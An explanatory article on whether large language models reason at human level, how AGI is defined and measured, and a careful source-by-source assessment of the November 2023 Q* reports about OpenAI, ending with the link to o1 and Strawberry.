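# Human-level reasoning in large language models: the limits of scaling and the Q* reports

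## The claims in dispute and what counts as evidence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. After this initial training, companies usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Since 2024, the strongest models have written out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Their results in mathematics and programming have intensified an old argument about whether such machines reason and whether building bigger ones leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth and depth of ability.

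Some people hold that LLMs already reason at human level, some that scaling them will produce AGI, and some that scaling never can. The dispute reached the newspapers in November 2023, when reports described an OpenAI research project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). It came up again in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra. Much of the disagreement comes from each side using the same words differently. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

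### From token to text

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs, each layer does two jobs. An attention step mixes into each position information from earlier positions, using weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the network converts the final position's vector into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

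p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The surrounding software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Writing an essay takes a few thousand of these rounds. Because the number of layers is fixed, each token gets the same depth of computation, however hard the question. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, partly gets around this limit because each step becomes input for the next.

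Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets the network's weights. The network predicts each next token in a very large corpus and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. The penalty does not distinguish reasoning from recall, because storing a published proof lowers it and so does learning a procedure that would find the proof. So "it only predicts the next word" correctly describes the training target but does not settle what the network computes to reach it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this target is special because predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

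After pretraining, developers train the network further on example answers and adjust it towards responses that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that an automatic check finds correct. This turns an ordinary LLM into a reasoning model. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so anything a user then tells the model is held only in its input text.

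Tokenization also complicates the evidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats tokenization as a lossy form of perception that causes trouble with spelling and brittleness when the input text is altered. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore have made an error more of perception than of reasoning.

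### Three things called scaling, two things called an LLM

Scaling can mean more pretraining, with a larger network, more text and more computation. It can mean more reinforcement learning, with more problems and more attempts at each. It can also mean more test-time compute, which is computation used while answering, on longer chains of thought or many tries, without changing the weights. Pretraining is limited by the supply of text, reinforcement learning by the supply of problems with checkable answers, and test-time compute by the money and time people will spend on each answer. A headline about scaling "hitting a wall" is hard to assess without knowing which kind of scaling it means. If returns from pretraining were shrinking, that alone would not show how much models could gain from longer chains of thought.

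The term "LLM" has a similar problem. The bare network has fixed weights, no calculator, and no memory beyond its context window, the tokens it can take in at once. Most people use the network only inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory, which lets it run code, search the web and reread notes from earlier sessions. Claims such as "LLMs cannot multiply long numbers reliably" or "LLMs cannot remember" may therefore be true of the bare network but not of the product people use.

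Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because developers often keep its inner workings private, its parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the network alone would not represent how the product behaves in use. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test also no longer measures memory. At a minimum, they propose giving the human comparison group the same tools.

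Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are much more suspicious of such help. They use "capability contortions" to describe cases where a strength covers for a weakness. Their main example is using enormous context windows in place of long-term memory, which they expect to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Which view is right depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a job should test the whole system, including any tools it uses. A claim that a transformer is mathematically unable to carry out some computation is about the network alone, and may not hold once a Python interpreter is added.

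### Reasoning by results and reasoning by process

Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles, and they judge it by what a system accomplishes, not how it works. Hendrycks and colleagues use a narrower definition, "on-the-spot reasoning", which means solving novel problems that cannot be solved by relying exclusively on learned habits and schemas. They also judge results, but they require the problems to be novel so that a system cannot succeed by looking the answer up.

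Judging by process means asking whether the model reached its answer from the premises or from the question's resemblance to one in its training data. A written chain of thought does not settle this, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

In people, too, good reasoning can lead to a worse result than poor reasoning. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" every time, but this time that answer gets the player shot. A dim player who has noticed no pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter would not call that intelligence, so they average success over a huge range of situations, where this kind of luck has little effect on the total.

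Their other example comes from chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, whereas IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. Their results at ordinary chess alone would not have revealed this difference. The practical reason to care about how a system reaches its answers seems to be that this predicts how it will do on problems nobody has tried yet. One way to test this is to alter a problem so that it needs the same reasoning but any stored answer becomes wrong. A critic might still insist that a system that passed every such test was not *really* reasoning. That is a respectable philosophical position, but no behavioural test bears on it, and it gives no reason to expect the system to fail.

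### What would count as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. It has never had one agreed meaning.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Deep Blue scores close to zero because it collects reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nowhere else. A crude learner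 that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher.

The formula puts no restriction on how the agent works inside, so an LLM is not disqualified for working by next-token prediction. But the formula cannot settle whether any LLM reasons at a human level, because nobody can compute K exactly and the scale does not define a human level.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disagrees with that approach. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in priors, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Skill is only the output of this process. With unlimited data, a developer can get a system to any level of skill at a given task without learning how it would handle the next one. Chollet also rejects an absolute scale of intelligence and wants systems measured against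 the range of tasks humans can do and how efficiently humans learn them.

LLMs look worse by this standard, since they are trained on far more text than any person could read. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, makes the same complaint in Musser's article: a truly intelligent system should not have to ingest the internet. In Chollet's scheme, a network that has finished training on a game is a frozen "skill program", and the intelligent system is the training procedure that made it. On a strict reading, a frozen LLM is therefore not the kind of thing to grade. But Chollet also says an engine is an intelligent system if it looks at an unfamiliar puzzle and writes a program to solve it, which an LLM in a suitable harness does. The classification therefore depends on whether one is assessing the network alone or the whole system.

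*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems on two axes, performance and generality, instead of treating AGI as a yes-or-no question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds: "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" above everyone. AlphaGo, the Go program, rates as Virtuoso on performance but narrow on generality. Systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging" AGI, the level below Competent, but that rating is two years old and should not be applied to current models. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the generality axis has only two values, narrow and general, and they propose five.

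OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a demanding test, but it measures something rather different from reasoning. A model could reason as well as any mathematician and still fail because it loses track of a month-long project or needs a person to check every step. OpenAI's use of the term has also changed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also worked with a definition based on $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

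Their own definition is an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data, and award up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
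|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, only 3 were for reasoning. It lost two on induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and one on adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). Its largest single loss was all ten points for long-term memory storage. So in August 2025 a model could come fairly close to full marks for reasoning and still be far from AGI.

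The total score deserves less trust than the profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that under equal weighting, a system that scores 90% on speed but has no lasting memory still gets nine points for speed. He doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

Definitions of "human-level" differ in which humans they use for comparison. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated person who is proficient at everything they list. In the definitions collected by *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, also requires reliability comparable to a human's.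 A model that gives excellent answers nine times out of ten and an absurd one the tenth time might outperform the median adult in Burnell's sample but not meet Marcus's definition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the trade-off well: definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while definitions based on skill acquisition may be so narrow that they measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

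### The claims, stated so that they could be wrong

One claim is that current LLMs already reason about as well as people do. Testing it requires specifying which people they are compared with, which tasks count, and whether tools are allowed. The claim covers only reasoning, so someone can accept it and still deny that AGI is here, as GPT-5's profile of abilities illustrates.

**Scaling will suffice.** The claim is that more pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, applied to networks of broadly the present kind, will produce AGI. The word "broadly" makes this hard to test. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes the scaling hypothesis as allowing for architectural refinements, and if every new idea counts as a refinement, the hypothesis cannot be proved wrong. People already disagree in this way about reasoning models, which believers in scaling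 see as providing another quantity to scale and sceptics see as an admission that pretraining was not enough.

**Scaling cannot suffice.** This can mean two different things. The first is that no amount of computation could produce AGI, even in principle, because the design lacks something AGI requires. Supporting this claim takes a proof or something close to one, and a single working counterexample would refute it. The second is that scaling will not produce AGI in practice, because data, money, electricity or patience will run out first. The evidence for this claim is trends and costs, and the claim means little without a date or a budget. It can be true even if the first claim is false.

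Bakshi's paper, a preprint by a single author at a law firm, makes an in-principle claim. It lists 23 constraints on general intelligence at several levels of description, from computation to law and economics, and argues that because no level reduces to another, continued scaling alone cannot produce AGI. The conclusion does not seem to follow. Bakshi takes his notion of irreducibility from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a higher-level property resists reduction because many different lower-level systems can realise it. That gives no reason to exclude a large trained network from those systems. To his credit, Bakshi attaches five predictions to the argument, each with a benchmark family and a condition that would refute it.

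### How much a result is worth

Suppose a model scores highly on a mathematics test. The score could come from reasoning, or it could come from recall, because the test problems or close copies of them were in the training data (contamination). To see how far the score separates these explanations, divide the probability of the result if the model reasons by its probability if the model recalls:

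likelihood ratio = P(result | reasons) / P(result | recalls)

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of reasoning after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The same score can be much stronger evidence of reasoning on one test than on another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that on a famous public test, a model that reasons would score highly with probability 0.9 and a model that recalls answers with probability 0.8. The ratio is about 1.1, so a high score should raise someone's confidence that the model reasons from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the test uses fresh variants of the problems, with new numbers and names and some altered conditions, and the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1. The ratio is 8.5, so a high score should raise the same person's confidence from 50% to about 89%.

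A low score on the fresh variants has probability 0.15 if the model reasons and 0.9 if it recalls. That likelihood ratio of one sixth lowers the probability that the model reasons from 50% to about 14%.

The strength of the evidence depends on those conditional probabilities, which people dispute for good reason in real cases. If the "fresh" variants had leaked into training, a model that relies on recall might score highly with probability 0.6, and the ratio for success would drop from 8.5 to about 1.4. If the variants required counting letters, which tokenization obscures, a model that reasons well might score highly only 30% of the time. A low score would then have a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.8, making it weak evidence against reasoning. For such reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues advise retesting with rephrased questions and with similar but distinct ones, while Burnell and colleagues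 ask for private test sets, several formats for each ability, and reports of how much results vary when the same system repeats the same task.

Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, provides a real example. In Bakshi's summary, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found GPT-4 models at or above human level on most tasks in a structured battery, while Shapira and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell substantially under adversarial rephrasing. Bakshi notes that the findings are compatible because the battery did not mainly test robustness. But if recall would also have produced good scores on the battery, the results on the rephrased questions count for more as evidence. Those models are now old, so the example is better evidence about testing than about what LLMs can do today.

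The labels "reasons" and "recalls" are also too crude. A model can recall a method and apply it correctly to new numbers, and it can reason well in algebra while guessing in geometry. The likelihood ratio still works if the rival explanations are specific, such as "has a general method for this type of problem" and "has stored solutions to these problems". It also applies to testimony. A leaked account of a breakthrough is strong evidence only if such an account would be much less likely to appear without a breakthrough. That is far from obvious inside a company full of excited researchers, rivals and investors, where such an account could appear anyway.

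## The Q* reports of November 2023

On 22 November 2023, Reuters and The Information reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve simple mathematics problems, and that some people inside the company found this alarming. Over the previous five days, OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with little explanation, and then reinstated him. To some journalists, a secret breakthrough seemed to explain the firing.

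### From the summit to the leak

On Thursday 16 November, Altman spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. He said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks, he had been in the room to see colleagues "push the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward". He did not say what they had discovered.

The board dismissed him the next day. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that the board said he had been "not consistently candid" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to The Information, an internal memo on 18 November blamed a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance". More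 than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and the Q* stories appeared the following evening.

### What Reuters and The Information reported

According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the letter and described it as one factor in a longer list of grievances, including worries about selling new technology before understanding its consequences. They did not specify the letter's safety concerns. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not respond to requests for comment.

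Only one of the two sources described Q*. This person said that some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. According to the source, the new model, given "vast computing resources", had solved certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, which made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not independently verify these capabilities. In its final wording, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "key developments" before the firing. Readers inferred that the letter was about Q*, although Reuters did not explicitly say so.

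A less dramatic part of the story was better sourced. Multiple people confirmed that OpenAI had formed an "AI scientist" team by merging groups called "Code Gen" and "Math Gen". One person said the team was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models so that the models could eventually do scientific work.

The Information gave more technical background and did not report a letter. It credited Sutskever with a breakthrough earlier in 2023 and named two senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had used his work to build Q*. The model could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, and a demonstration had circulated inside OpenAI in recent weeks. The Information traced the work to a 2021 project called GPT-Zero, whose team thought that language models might achieve more with more time and computing power for each answer, an approach known as test-time compute.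 This history makes Q* seem more like part of a research programme than a sudden discovery.

The Information's source said some employees believed Altman had been alluding to this work at the summit. The dates fit only loosely, since Altman spoke of the last couple of weeks and the reported breakthrough was months old. He may have meant the demonstration or something else.

The following week, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote in *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* (2023) that her publication's article was "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. Other outlets were less careful than either. The technology site 9to5Mac reported that the researchers' letter had suggested Q* could let AI "surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks", but those words come from Reuters' explanation of how OpenAI defines AGI, which Reuters did not attribute to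 the letter. 9to5Mac then reasoned that if Altman had hidden such a breakthrough, that would explain both the complaint about his candour and the speed of his dismissal.

### What Murati told the staff

Reuters revised its story within hours, and the most important changes concerned Murati. A senior executive's confirmation to employees would have been much better evidence of the letter than two anonymous accounts.

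Reuters first reported that Murati had told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions", according to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023). This would make the letter a cause of the firing. In a weaker early version, carried by TRT World, one source said that Murati had mentioned Q* to employees on Wednesday and told them that someone had sent the board a letter before the weekend's events. By the next morning, when Hetzner (2023) summarised the story for Fortune in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, Reuters had changed the wording again. This version said that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in an internal message after Reuters contacted the company, and it still relied on one unnamed source.

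An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on their accuracy. If so, her message did not independently confirm the reports. The sequence may have been that Reuters asked OpenAI about a letter, Murati warned staff that a story about a letter was coming, and someone then described her warning to Reuters as an acknowledgement. The revised wording is compatible with this sequence but does not prove it.

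The Verge wrote that Bolton had "refuted" the claim about Murati, which goes too far. Bolton disputed the account of what Murati had said, but she did not deny in her statement that the letter or the project existed.

Reuters also toned down some of its language about AGI. The early version, carried by TRT World, gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "smarter than humans", while the later one used a definition close to that in the company's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. Reuters changed its account of Altman's remarks at the summit from a hint that AGI was in sight to a hint at "major advances".

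### The denials

The Verge published the first contradiction the same night, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that OpenAI's research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this was one source against Reuters' two. It added that the dispute was about whether the board had received a letter, and that either account could be true without OpenAI having made a real breakthrough towards AGI.

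More denials followed. On 27 November, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board had never received any formal communication about Q*. The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who gave the same account and added that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written a letter. The number of denials adds little evidence, because the sources were all anonymous and The Verge, Platformer and The Messenger could have been talking to some of the same people. People close to the board might also have wanted to protect it.

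A different letter has sometimes added to the confusion. It appeared briefly on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and purportedly came from OpenAI staff. It accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "deceit and manipulation". Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left its board in 2018, shared a link to it. According to Platformer, the board never received this letter either.

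The accounts may be easier to reconcile than they look. Researchers could have drafted a letter and not sent it, or raised their concerns informally with one director. If The Information was right that Sutskever, who sat on the board, had led the research, then at least one director already knew about Q*. Even if the board never received a letter, a director could still have had Q* in mind.

The Atlantic had the most informative reporting on how significant Q* was. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to math problems. They doubted that it was the kind of breakthrough that should cause existential dread. An OpenAI spokesperson would not discuss Q* but told the magazine that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions.

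People directly involved in the events also suggested that a safety emergency had not caused them. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, said that the board had not acted over a specific safety issue, though it had reportedly not given him its detailed reasoning in writing. Toner wrote on leaving the board that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". According to the technology site BGR, Murati said that the events had nothing to do with AI safety.

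Altman formally returned as chief executive on 29 November and gave an interview to The Verge. In OODA Loop's excerpt, he repeatedly declined to say why the board had fired him. The Decoder reported that he called Q* an "unfortunate leak" when asked about it and would not comment further. It took this as indirect confirmation, which seems reasonable for the project's existence, because there has to be something to leak. His remark does not confirm the letter, the mathematics or the importance of either. The following year, Altman again declined to discuss Q*, this time with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Futurism.

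### Later testimony about the firing

Several of those involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, at the request of one or all of them, and had sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He did not mention Q* in his answers about the memo or the board's process.

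The safety dispute mentioned in the deposition concerned a product. Part of Sutskever's memo, based on what Murati had told him, accused Altman of misleading her about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, had to go before an internal safety board. In recorded testimony that the court heard in May 2026, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip that review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). The two accounts apparently describe the same episode.

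At the trial, Sutskever said that by the time of the vote he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His doubts therefore went back to at least 2022, before the breakthrough that The Information described. The Information had suggested that his concerns about the research helped explain his part in the firing. Those concerns may have added to his doubts about Altman but cannot have caused them in the first place.

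Other witnesses also spoke about honesty and oversight. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley came somewhat closer to the subject of Q*, testifying that doubts were growing about the board's oversight of the commercial business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her testimony shows concern about future systems, but it is much less specific than a letter about a particular algorithm.

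These trial reports do not include a letter about Q* among the reasons for the firing. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, as Gold and Delouya describe in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026), and evidence that he had concealed a breakthrough from the board would have helped their case. But news reports leave out most of what witnesses say, so the omission is only modest evidence that Q* mattered little to the firing, and it is no evidence against the project itself. The court eventually dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported.

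The speed of the firing can also be explained without Q*. Platformer's sources said the board wanted to act before Altman found out and organised resistance. In his deposition, Sutskever attributed the rush to inexperience.

### Guesses about the name

OpenAI did not explain the name, so outsiders looked for an algorithm that fitted it. Their two favourites were Q-learning and A* search.

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and adjusts the estimate:

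Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose a move has an estimate of 2. The program makes the move, gets no immediate reward, and reaches a position whose best option has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 − 2) = 5.5. High estimates spread backwards in this way, one step at a time, to the moves that lead to them. If the program tries every move often enough and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates in a table of this kind converge on the values for the best possible play. Textbooks write these optimal values as Q*, which is the main reason for the guess.

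For a language model, the situation could be a question plus the solution so far, the action could be the next step, and the reward could be 1 for a correct final answer. This design is coherent, but the notation alone does not show that OpenAI used it.

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a method for finding the cheapest route through a network, such as the shortest drive between two towns. For each place n it has reached, the program computes

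f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It always extends the route with the lowest f. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects for extension is a cheapest one. In a version for reasoning, each place would be a partial solution and a trained model would supply h. The guarantee would then usually be lost, since a trained model can overestimate.

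Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors* used a seating problem to show why search might help. GPT-4 had to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables of three while keeping certain people apart. It filled three tables and then got stuck, because Henry, Louise and Margaret all had to sit apart and only two tables remained. None of its earlier choices was wrong by itself, but it needed to go back and try a different arrangement, which is awkward in an ordinary chain of thought.

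One author, who said he had no inside sources, guessed that Q* combined a language model with the kind of search used in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ideally with reinforcement learning as well. AlphaGo's designers had also used the letter Q for their estimate of how good a move was. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought Q* was probably an attempt at planning and noted that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, who had built AI systems for poker and Diplomacy, to work on that. In June 2023, Brown had written that he wanted to make the methods behind those systems general, and that answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive might be worth it for a new cancer drug.

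Online commenters suggested other explanations for the name, including a link to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft. Others replied that academics had for months been publishing work that combined language models with search, so even a correct guess would not show that Q* was unprecedented. OpenAI neither confirmed nor rejected any of these theories in the November reporting. The first-hand accounts its researchers gave later are better evidence than the name.

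### What grade-school mathematics could show

Reuters' source did not name a test, but OpenAI had released a well-known one, GSM8K, in 2021. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a rival family of models, lists scores of 92.0% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 95.7% for the GPT-4 Turbo version dated 6 November 2023. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), a benchmarking study, lists a top score of 92.1%.

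More than two weeks before the Q* stories, OpenAI had a model that missed only about one in twenty-three of these problems. The Information's claim that basic mathematics was difficult for existing models was out of date if it meant problems like these. Q*'s ability to solve problems it had not seen was not remarkable either, because the GSM8K test problems are also supposed to be new to the model. A program no better than GPT-4 would have fitted Reuters' description, so the description hardly distinguishes a breakthrough from ordinary progress.

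The result could still have been important, depending on how OpenAI got it. Understanding AI described an experiment that OpenAI published with GSM8K in 2021. A model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated highest. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model with 30 times as many parameters and no verifier. A similar score can therefore come from a much larger model or from a small one that makes many attempts.

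Without knowing the method, the model's size and a baseline for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI could tell what kind of result Q* was. If a small model had improved from 20% to 90% by practising on problems without human-written solutions, that would have been a discovery about training, even though GPT-4 had already scored higher. A giant model that reached 90% through ordinary pretraining would not have been news. Reuters' phrase "vast computing resources" fits both cases and leaves unclear whether the computation went into training or into answering.

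"Grade-school" may also have been a loose description. *ChatGLM* reports that on the MATH set of competition problems, the March version of GPT-4 scored 52.9% and the November version 64.3%, which left far more room for a surprising improvement than on grade-school problems. OpenAI's published research had already moved on to MATH by May 2023. But "grade-school" would be an odd description of competition mathematics.

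Reuters explained the connection to AGI by saying that math problems have only one right answer, so mastering them would imply reasoning more like a human's. Hetzner drew a similar conclusion in Fortune. But a child who can do grade-school arithmetic can also do many other things, and a program with the same test score may be able to do none of them. Having a single right answer does allow the automatic checking that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs, which gives researchers a good reason to be optimistic about further progress in mathematics. None of the November reports contained evidence on whether the skill would carry over to work with no answer key.

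Understanding AI doubted that Q* was the crucial step to AGI but suggested it might be an important one towards general reasoning. Gary Marcus was more dismissive. When someone posted a screenshot of Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, answering that Australia does not exist, Marcus replied sarcastically that he was glad OpenAI had made its breakthrough.

### The claims one by one

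| Claim | Source | Contradiction or doubt | Status at the end of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Reuters; The Information; two people who spoke to The Atlantic | None; Altman spoke of an "unfortunate leak" | Very likely true, without official confirmation |
| Q* solved grade-school mathematics with vast computing resources | One person who spoke to Reuters; The Information reported similar abilities | No direct denial; Reuters could not verify it | Plausible, but with no published test, score or model size |
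| Researchers wrote a warning letter | Two people who spoke to Reuters | The Messenger's sources said it was unclear that a letter ever existed | Unverified; no copy had surfaced |
| The board received the letter | The same two people | Sources of The Verge, Platformer and The Messenger | Disputed, with more reporting against it than for it |
| Murati confirmed the letter to staff | One person who spoke to Reuters | OpenAI said she had only described the media reports | Disputed; Reuters had weakened its wording |
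| The letter contributed to the firing | Two people who spoke to Reuters, as one factor among several | The Verge's source; OpenAI's statement to The Atlantic | Doubtful |
| Altman's summit remark was about Q* | Some employees' belief, as The Information reported it | Altman did not say what he meant | Unconfirmed |
| Q* was a breakthrough towards AGI | The opinion of some at OpenAI, through one person who spoke to Reuters | The Atlantic's two sources; Marcus | No public evidence |
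| The name referred to Q-learning or A* | Outside guesses | OpenAI did not comment | Speculation |

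## How reasoning models are trained, and their link to Q*

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, ten months after the Q* stories. Fortune (2024) reported that the company called it "Strawberry" internally and had designed it to spend more time computing before it replied. It spent most of that time on a chain of thought that users paid for but could not see. Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that OpenAI suggested budgeting around 25,000 tokens for this chain of thought. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o could write at most 16,384 tokens in a whole reply.

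If Q* was an early version of o1, outsiders now know a good deal about the kind of research it involved, because a rival laboratory has published a method that reaches scores similar to o1's.

### From Q* to Strawberry to o1

The link between Strawberry and o1 is solid. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1's release, the host introduced her guests as researchers on "Project Strawberry, or o1", and none of them objected.

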